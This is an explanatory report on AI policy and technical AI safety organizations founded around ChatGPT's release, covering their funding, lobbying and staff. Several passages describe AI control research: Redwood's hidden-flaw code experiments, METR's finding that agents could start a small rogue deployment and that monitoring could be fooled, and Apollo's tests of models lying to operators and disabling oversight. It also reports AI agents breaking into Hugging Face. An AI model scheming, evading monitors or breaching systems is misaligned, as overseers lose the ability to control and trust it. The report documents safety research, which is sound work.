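# AI policy organizations and technical AI safety organizations founded since ChatGPT

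## The two kinds of organization before ChatGPT

An artificial intelligence (AI) policy organization is a body outside government that works on laws, rules or public opinion about AI. Some of these organizations want strict rules for AI developers, and others want as few as possible. A technical AI safety organization is a nonprofit or company whose main work is research, testing or tools to make AI systems safe. Both kinds existed in small numbers before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and both multiplied afterwards.

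Many early organizations were founded out of concern about catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Others, such as the AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, focused more on harms already visible, like surveillance and unfair decisions by software.

### What they do all day

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, is a think tank, meaning a policy organization that mainly produces research and advice for officials. An analyst there might spend a month working out where a country gets its AI chips, write up the result, and explain to a congressional staffer what it means for export rules.

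The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also began with far more money than most. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. Open Philanthropy noted that the founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET later reported that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. A further $42 million from Open Philanthropy took its total above $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

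An advocacy group is a policy organization that pushes for particular laws or decisions through lobbying, campaigning or public pressure. A think tank might explain what three versions of a bill would do, while an advocacy group picks one and asks legislators to vote for it. Many organizations do both kinds of work.

In the United States, the tax code gives organizations a reason to separate research from lobbying. Donors to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the law limits how much the organization may lobby. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. A group that wants to do research and also lobby heavily will often set up one of each.

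Policy organizations need staff who understand both AI and government, and policy fellowships exist partly to supply them. A policy fellowship is a paid, fixed-term programme that trains people for policy work or places them in government or think tanks. These fellowships existed on a modest scale before ChatGPT. In December 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $246,564 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy, and it gave another $239,061 the next year.

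Work at a technical safety organization looks more like work in a computer science laboratory. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is known for AI control, the study of how to use an AI model safely even if it is trying to get around its supervisors. In a typical control experiment, researchers instruct a model to write working code with a hidden flaw. A second, weaker model checks the code and passes the most suspicious pieces to a human, who has time to read only a few. The researchers then measure how often the flaw gets through, change the checking procedure and repeat the experiment.

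Redwood relies on donations. A safety startup, by contrast, is a technical safety organization set up as a company and funded by investors who expect a return. Conjecture, which opened in London in 2022, raised about $25 million in venture capital in its first years, when a typical grant in the field was a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

### The policy side in 2022

In late 2022 there were few AI policy organizations, mostly university centres and think tanks. Besides CSET there was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in Oxford in 2018 and studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London was founded in 2019, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in 2021.

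The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, was an exception. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter on AI safety, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million that year. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million, so by 2022 it was a wealthy advocacy group in a field with hardly any others.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a rough count of organizations in the field, with their founding years and type of work. Its non-technical table has 25 entries that date from before 2023, including the policy teams of two AI developers. Only three are labeled "advocacy": the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the Center for AI Safety, which had only just opened.

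This evidence about lobbying is indirect, because the labels describe what the organizations were doing in 2025, and a group that had campaigned and folded by then could easily be missing. Still, many groups would have to be missing for there to have been a lobby rather than just the three. Legislators who heard about catastrophic risk from AI in 2022 mostly heard about it from researchers, who were not asking them to vote for anything in particular.

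Staff numbers were also small. They are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one FTE. The same analysis estimated that about 100 FTEs worked on the non-technical side in 2022 and about 300 on the technical side. Such figures depend on what counts as relevant work. The table lists the Leverhulme Centre at 25 FTEs, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on advanced AI.

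### The technical side was already growing

Technical safety research started earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. For most of the 2010s, these organizations produced philosophy and mathematics about AI systems that did not yet exist. In 2024, MIRI turned to policy and the Future of Humanity Institute closed.

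Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) followed in 2021. ARC works on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and in 2022 it added a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety, Conjecture and Apart Research were founded in 2022.

So did Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and makes forecasts. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety each appear in both the technical and the non-technical table of the 2025 analysis. Anthropic, also founded in 2021, employed many safety researchers, but it develops AI models and so falls outside the definition used here.

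Technical safety organizations were already being founded in growing numbers before ChatGPT, so its release may not explain all of the later growth. The technical table lists three entries from 2020, nine from 2021 and 14 from 2022. These counts somewhat overstate the trend, because several entries are university research groups and one is a single independent researcher. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it cannot explain the organizations that had opened by that summer.

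By 2020 it looked likely that powerful AI would come from large neural networks, so researchers could experiment on real systems. Funding became available at about the same time. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, the year it opened, and $10.7 million in 2022.

The organizations below all began before 2023 and, according to the 2025 analysis, were still at work in the same field in that year.

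| Organization | Founding year | Kind | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Policy | Advocacy |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | Policy | Governance |
| GovAI | 2018 | Policy | Governance research |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2018 | Policy | Governance |
| CSET | 2019 | Policy | Research on security and technology |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2019 | Policy | Governance |
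| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 2021 | Policy | Governance |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Technical | Safety of systems that learn from rewards |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Technical | AI control |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Technical | Theory of alignment |
| FAR AI | 2022 | Technical | Mixed safety research |
| Apart Research | 2022 | Technical | Mixed safety research |
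| Conjecture | 2022 | Technical (startup) | Mixed safety research |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Both | Research and advocacy |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Both | Data and forecasting |

### Who paid for it

Three funders recur in accounts of these organizations. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It funded both think tanks and technical laboratories, and its median AI safety grant has been about $257,000.

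The Survival and Flourishing Fund came second. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies most of its money. The fund has supported GovAI, Redwood and FAR AI, among others, since 2019. Its median grant for AI safety was $100,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, with a median of $25,000, often to one person who wanted to retrain or try out a research idea. It partly depended on Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its income in 2022. About half came from direct donations.

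All three funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and in particular to longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live far in the future is a moral priority. An applicant rejected by one funder therefore had few others to try, and those were run by people with similar views. This is much of the reason people were excited when a fourth funder appeared in February 2022 with plans to outspend the rest.

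### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The newcomer was the FTX Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund aimed to spend up to $1 billion in 2022, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) gives the planned minimum as $100 million.

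The fund's open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund also gave more than 100 people, known as regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to grant at their own discretion. It usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours. By mid-2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth about $20 million, were for AI.

The field lost one of its main funders when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. ChatGPT came out 19 days later. The public began to take an interest in the field's subject that month, and politicians did soon afterwards.

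The published totals for the Future Fund's spending measure different things. The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reports that the fund's website listed $160 million in grants and investments in September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds another $50 million promised by regrantors. This may count some money twice, because the fund's mid-year total already included $31 million from regrantors.

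Both figures count money that was promised, including some that was never accepted. The research organization MITRE decided against a $485,000 grant and had to ask the fund to remove it from the website, according to Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*.

The FTX Foundation said in October 2022 that it had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund. Deccan Herald's *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement* adds that it was unclear how much of this had reached recipients and how much was due in later instalments. A second figure of $90 million, from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg News, is the amount the fund had promised but would never pay.

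Subtracting that second figure from the $160 million leaves about $70 million paid out, or $120 million if the starting total is $210 million. The foundation's own claim falls between the two, so recipients probably got around half of what the fund promised.

Only part of this went to AI safety. One estimate from the fund's grant list is $32 million between February and August 2022, and a stricter count of named grants is $18.7 million. Even the lower figure is a lot for half a year in this field, since Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

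Recipients also could not be sure of keeping the money they had received. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts made before the collapse, especially in the last three months. According to the court's examiner, quoted in Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX group and collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without litigation. These figures cover all the causes FTX gave to, not only AI.

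In 2022, its first year, the Center for AI Safety received at least $6.5 million from FTX. In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked a court for a subpoena to obtain the center's records (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*, 2023).

Organizations that had never taken FTX money were also hurt, since they now had to compete for funding with those that had. In November, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk and its other longtermist causes, partly because of FTX and partly because the price of Meta shares had fallen. It also invited applications from grantees stranded by FTX's collapse, but said in the notice, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, that it would judge them by its usual standard and expected that standard to rise.

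Open Philanthropy raised its bar for longtermist grants when it ended the pause. It estimated that only about 55% of its longtermist grant money from the previous 18 months would have met the new bar. It still expected its total longtermist spending to hold steady or grow, because so many good projects now had no other backer.

The smaller funders had less money to give. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that the causes FTX had supported lost, in total, several hundred million dollars a year compared with what people had expected before the collapse. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out, the Long-Term Future Fund was still $450,000 a month short.

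## Policy organizations founded in 2023 and 2024

Politicians became interested in AI in the spring of 2023, just after the field's donors had cut back. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

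Between the two letters, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should license the most capable AI models. To act on his proposal, senators would have needed to know which models it covered and who could test them. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of closed forums on AI in September.

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. The European Commission had drafted the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and in autumn 2023 EU negotiators argued over whether it should bind the makers of general-purpose models like GPT-4. France, Germany and Italy resisted this, but the final law, in force since August 2024, does cover those companies.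 It left much of the detail to a code of practice and technical standards, so small groups of experts could still influence the rules after the law passed.

The main policy organizations founded in 2023 and 2024 are listed below. Most of the staff figures are rough September 2025 estimates from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, based mainly on each group's website. The analysis doesn't include Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose staff figure comes from its tax filing, or the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

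| Organization | Founded | Founder | Main method | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | Brad Carson, Eric Gastfriend | Lobbying | 8 (2024) |
| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | Daniel Colson | Polling | 1 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2023 | Began inside Rethink Priorities | Research | No estimate |
| SaferAI | 2023 | Siméon Campos | Research and ratings | 14 |
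| Safe AI Forum | 2023 | Fynn Heide, Conor McGurk | Meetings of scientists | 8 |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Joep Meindertsma | Protest | 20 |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Andrea Miotti | Campaigns and lobbying | 10 |
| CeSIA | 2024 | Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and others | Training and campaigns | 5 |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Forecasting | 5 |

### Research

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had an easier start than most because it began inside Rethink Priorities, a research group linked to effective altruism. Rethink Priorities was funding IAPS when the institute started publishing in late September 2023, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance, so the institute's first money came indirectly from Open Philanthropy.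 The institute's stated aim was to reduce the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

SaferAI, in Paris, scores AI developers on how well they identify and control the dangers of their models. Its staff have also contributed to the code of practice and the standards that detail the EU AI Act's requirements. By 2025 it had about as many people working on AI safety as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is five years older.

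The Safe AI Forum mainly runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place in Oxfordshire in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on a list of things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. The list is not binding, but it gives Chinese and Western officials a text that their own scientists have already accepted.

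Several smaller groups opened in 2024. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts CARMA, which works on managing AI risks, at 10 people, and the Cosmos Institute and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance at five each. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has three, and the AI Standards Lab has two. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps employees who want to report dangers inside AI companies, has five. AI Lab Watch, which monitored those companies from outside, had one.

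### Polling and forecasting

Two of the new groups reached large audiences with very few staff. One was the AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson launched in August 2023 at age 30. He had already founded a cryptocurrency startup and a company for finding personal assistants. He told Matsakis that the institute's first funding came from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

The institute's first poll, which YouGov carried out, found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Axios, Vox and others reported on its polls and research. By October the institute claimed to have met two dozen lawmakers, and it planned to start formal lobbying.

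Polls were useful because the older think tanks had little to offer a politician who asked whether voters cared about AI. But polls are weak evidence of how much voters care. Someone who has hardly thought about AI will still pick an answer when a pollster asks about slowing it down, and an organization that wanted limits on AI chose these questions. The 2025 estimate of one staff member may omit contractors, but it doesn't suggest that the organization grew.

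The AI Futures Project tries to forecast how AI will develop and when. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in April 2024. He had risked losing his shares in OpenAI by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. In 2021 he had published a year-by-year sketch of AI progress that held up well, which gave him some credibility as a forecaster.

In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the next month that he had read it. A story like this is persuasive partly because it is specific, but each specific step makes the whole less likely to come true as written. The project published its models and assumptions with the story, so critics could dispute particular numbers.

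### Lobbying in Washington

The field hardly lobbied before 2023. The Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist in autumn 2023. The Center for AI Policy, which opened that year and has since closed, met with congressional staff hundreds of times. The AI Policy Network has lobbied Congress since early 2024 under Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the best-documented of the new lobbying groups. Its co-founder Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company for addiction treatment with his father, told Matsakis in October 2023 that he was funding ARI entirely himself. A job listing said ARI would "become one of the major players influencing AI policy." Brad Carson, ARI's president and other co-founder, was better known in Washington. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team* lists him as a former congressman and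 former acting under secretary of defense.

They set ARI up as a 501(c)(4) so it could lobby freely. In its first calendar year, before its substantive work began in 2024, it took in $501,673 and spent $23,064, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings.

ARI hired much as a company would, bringing in Doug Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, who had worked in the White House budget office. Calidas's salary in 2024 was $438,631, according to the filing on Siviq, so one month of it was more than a typical grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. ARI also paid $467,500 to two outside lobbying firms that year. His salary and the lobbying fees together made up about a third of ARI's spending for the year.

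Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded in 2024, reported spending $230,000 on lobbying from July to September 2024, in a quarterly disclosure required by US law. Its lobbyists worked on AI governance in general and on the budget bill for the Commerce Department, which housed the government's new AI Safety Institute.

ARI later took on more familiar issues. Legis1, a trade publication that follows lobbying, lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act and H.R. 1 among the bills ARI worked on. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. H.R. 1 was that year's large budget bill, and an early version would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Because so many organizations lobbied on it, there is no good way to determine how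 much ARI contributed to the result.

### Protest and public campaigns

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023. It wants an international treaty that stops the training of the most powerful AI systems until someone can show they are safe. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's office in Brussels that May, and it has since held others outside AI companies and before international summits.

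In June 2025 PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model. Publishing that information is a much smaller demand than a treaty, and a company could meet it. PauseAI US, a separate organization, had more than 15 local groups by 2025. It held protests and more than 100 meetings with policymakers.

Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at the AI safety startup Conjecture, founded the London-based group ControlAI. The group began with public campaigns around the Bletchley summit and the AI Act. It campaigned against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) and later turned to the risk that AI systems smarter than humans could escape control.

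It then spent much of its time briefing members of the British parliament individually. By December 2025 more than 100 of them had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, a large number for an organization with an estimated 10 staff. But signing a statement is easy for a politician, and Britain still had no such law.

CeSIA, whose French name means Centre for AI Safety, opened in Paris in 2024. It teaches courses on AI safety and runs campaigns. In September 2025, as the United Nations General Assembly met, more than 200 prominent people signed a public call, which CeSIA helped organize, for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI.

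### The links to effective altruism

In October 2023, two news outlets described the new policy groups as one network. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A week later, Matsakis found in Semafor that most of the new AI think tanks in Washington had links to effective altruism.

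These links differed in strength. IAPS depended on money from Open Philanthropy, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a founder's involvement in effective altruism as a student. For ARI and the AI Policy Institute, the evidence at the time was mostly about their founders' pasts. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard, and Colson had co-directed a project to start such groups at every college.

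But ARI's link soon became stronger when Open Philanthropy gave it $3 million over two years, and another $3 million to a sister organization. In ARI's case, most of the documented connection came after Matsakis described it.

Critics also told Politico they feared that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as covertly influential and tied to OpenAI and Anthropic. If both worries were right, Congress would leave the companies' current products alone, and people friendly to the companies would help write any later rules.

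Open Philanthropy published its grants to these organizations on its website, so "covert" was too strong a word for its funding. The word better describes the AI Policy Institute's anonymous donors. Still, congressional staffers might easily not have known who paid the fellows working alongside them, so the reporting did give people in Washington new information.

Criticism came from the left and the right. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks linked to effective altruism of using their access to the Biden administration to promote an arms race with China. By September 2026, the suspicion was more about a single company, Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), an investigation for the conservative Washington Examiner, objected that groups presenting themselves as independent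 were backed by Anthropic's allies.

IAPS did not reply to Matsakis, who also noted that Colson had been trying to distance himself from effective altruism since Sam Bankman-Fried's arrest. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives its answer in its funding rules. *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* commits the group to taking no money from for-profit corporations or foreign organizations and to operating independently of its donors. It also lists current harms among the group's concerns, alongside national security and emerging risks.

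That answer is only partly convincing. ARI still lists Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, as a donor. Carson also co-founded Public First Action, a campaign group. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the group $20 million. ARI can keep its rule about corporate money while its president raises corporate money for another group.

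Evidence that the new groups narrowed the debate is harder to find. Among the new groups in this report with public filings, ARI had the most money, and it lobbied on a law about fake intimate images, a present harm of the kind the critics wanted Congress to address. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) concluded that Congress had not meaningfully regulated AI by early 2026. So if attention to catastrophic risk did displace other subjects, it had not led to a major law by then.

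Many other groups also lobbied Congress on AI. The number of clients whose lobbyists mentioned AI tripled in 2023, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. By 2025 lobbyists were representing 774 organizations on AI, Truthout reports, and the new think tanks were a tiny fraction of them. The critics have a stronger case about the fellows, because they worked inside the offices that the other groups were trying to reach.

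### Groups with other backers

Some money came from outside effective altruism. ARI's donors include Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Older organizations focused on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, had their own funders and kept operating.

Far fewer new groups set out to oppose regulation. One was the Abundance Institute, which opened in Utah in 2024 and argues that heavy rules would stop people from benefiting from new technologies, including AI. Its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission.

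Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that the Digital First Project, another voice on that side, had no legal existence of its own. Its director, Nathan Leamer, described it as a project within American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) that an executive of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory had set up in 2022.

American Resolve raised $547,000 in 2023 from donors it did not name and spent $399,473, of which $344,038 went to Targeted Victory. Congressional committees and the White House nevertheless quoted Leamer, who later became head of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of an industry-backed super PAC. The AI Policy Institute, on the opposing side, didn't name its first donors either.

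The most likely reason for the imbalance is that opponents of regulation didn't need new groups yet. Technology companies already had lobbyists, trade associations, and the support of free-market think tanks. People worried about catastrophic risk had to build nearly all of this from scratch. Industry launched its large new campaign groups in 2025, once several states had started to pass AI laws.

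### Which grew most

ARI grew the most of any group that publishes accounts. Its income in 2024 was $5.2 million, about ten times the year before, and it spent $2.6 million, according to its filing on Siviq.

ARI had less money available than its income figure suggests. Nonprofits count a multi-year grant as income when the donor promises it, and at the end of 2024, $3.1 million of ARI's assets was money it had not yet received. It had about $265,000 in cash, enough for roughly five weeks at that year's average rate of spending. Most of the promised money was probably from Open Philanthropy's grant, which was close to that size.

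ARI has a sister organization for research and education, the Center for Responsible Innovation. Open Philanthropy gave the center $3 million over two years, and the center's filing on Siviq shows income of $4.6 million and spending of just under $1 million in 2024. If both of Open Philanthropy's grants date from that year, they made up around three fifths of the pair's combined income. ARI, which one man was funding in October 2023, would then have depended mainly on Open Philanthropy a year later.

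ARI's lobbying spending kept growing. Legis1 puts the total at $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026, an average of $350,000 to $400,000 a quarter. That is well above the $230,000 ARI reported for the third quarter of 2024.

The total is approximate. Legis1 lists $140,000 for one outside firm, Navigators Global, but ARI's tax filing shows that it paid the firm $240,000 in 2024 alone. The trend is still clear enough, and ARI hired another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, in January 2026.

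By June 2026 ARI also had a political action committee, which can give money to candidates. The committee filed a report that month ahead of New York's primary election (ARI PAC, 2026). In August 2026 Carson was a lead signatory of a letter asking President Trump to investigate OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ARI lists the Washington Post's report on the letter among its press coverage.

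The AI companies were still spending far more. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is about 70% of what ARI had spent in roughly two years. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards among other things, so some of that money may have gone to causes ARI also supports.

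Ranking the organizations by staff would give a different order. ARI had eight employees in 2024, fewer than the 2025 estimates for PauseAI, SaferAI or ControlAI. But these headcounts are hard to compare, because a protest group can rely on part-time organizers while ARI paid former senior officials, and estimates taken from websites may include volunteers.

Governments hired for non-technical work at about the same pace as new organizations outside them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 14 non-technical organizations that started in 2023 or 2024 outside the British, American and EU governments, excluding older groups that changed purpose. Together they had about 94 people. The three offices those governments opened in the same two years had about 85 people in non-technical work, including 50 at the European AI Office.

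## Technical nonprofits and startups founded in 2023 and 2024

People who founded technical safety organizations in 2023 and 2024 could raise money from donors or investors. Some started nonprofits, others started companies, and a few later switched from one to the other. At least three ended up as public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

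*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 22 technical organizations founded in 2023 and 2024 that were still active in September 2025, not counting government bodies and one professor's research group. Together they had about 165 people. More than half worked at four organizations (METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce), and 14 of the 22 had five people or fewer.

The staff estimates here are as rough as those for policy organizations. The estimates for security companies look especially low, perhaps because they leave out engineers and sales staff.

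| Organization | Founded | Legal form | Main work | Staff (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2023 | Nonprofit | Testing AI agents | 31 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Nonprofit, then company from 2026 | Tests for hidden goals, monitoring software | 19 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Nonprofit | How models develop during training | 8 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Company | How models work inside | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | Nonprofit | Tools for inspecting models | 15 |
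| Palisade Research | 2024 | Nonprofit | Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour | 6 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | Company | Models that are easier to understand | 4 |
| Gray Swan AI | 2024 | Company | AI security | 3 |
| Virtue AI | 2024 | Company | AI security | 3 |
| Luthien | 2024 | Nonprofit, then company from 2026 | AI control | 1 |

### METR

METR began as the testing team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the team in 2022, and it tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude while still part of ARC. The team announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Its new name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Unlike most new nonprofits, METR started with staff and contacts.

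In 2023 the team, then called ARC Evals, also described the basic parts of a "responsible scaling policy." An AI developer with such a policy decides in advance which dangerous abilities to test for and which safeguards to add if a model has them. Many developers have since adopted one.

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They give the same tasks to a model and estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2025 they found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Wall Street investors now study a chart of this trend for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down, according to a New York Times profile reprinted in The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?*

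More recently, METR has tested models inside the companies that make them. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it.

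A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors could not see the researcher's notes, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. An AI model that has to write out its reasoning would be easier to catch, because the monitors could read that reasoning.

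Donors pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED that raised about $38 million for METR and the research organization RAND to build tests for dangerous AI abilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's donors are more varied than those of most organizations in the field, so it depends much less on funders close to effective altruism.

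In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its staff grew far more slowly, from an estimated 31 people in 2025 to the roughly 35 that Business Standard reported for 2026. Even if each of those 35 cost $500,000 a year, $71 million would pay them for about four years.

In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring because AI companies were raising their pay so fast. In 2026 she told Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money, when METR's job advertisements offered up to $503,000. By November METR listed at least 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff.

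METR takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. Barnes had said METR was open to donations from these companies' individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes any gift made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

METR tests unreleased models from four competing companies, which also makes it an attractive target for theft. In 2026, attackers stole a key it used to access public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

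### Apollo Research

Apollo Research opened in London in 2023 to study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a typical test, researchers give a model a goal and let it find evidence that its operators want something else. They then check whether the model lies to the operators or switches off their monitoring to pursue the goal it was given.

In 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published evidence that leading models could scheme in such tests. By 2025 it was running tests for all the major AI developers, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. These tests show that a model can scheme when a situation gives it an incentive to, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would scheme in ordinary use.

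Apollo has since turned to the harder question of whether and why scheming will appear in future models, for example as developers train them on longer tasks. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) calls this work the "Science of Scheming."

Apollo started under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that handles a new group's money and legal paperwork. Open Philanthropy supported it from June 2023 and later gave it another $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research General Support*). In December 2024 Apollo was still asking for donations.

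In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Apollo had raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y, and more investors wanted to join than it had room for. The announcement named the investors but not the amount.

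Donors had paid for the research that the new company wanted to use, so Apollo asked an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the company bought what it needed at that price. Apollo plans to spend the nonprofit's remaining money on the original mission, for example by supporting others working on testing AI models.

The company's first product is Watcher, which monitors all of a programmer's AI coding agents in real time and steps in when one does something dangerous. A programmer might let several agents edit files and run commands at once, with no time to read everything they do.

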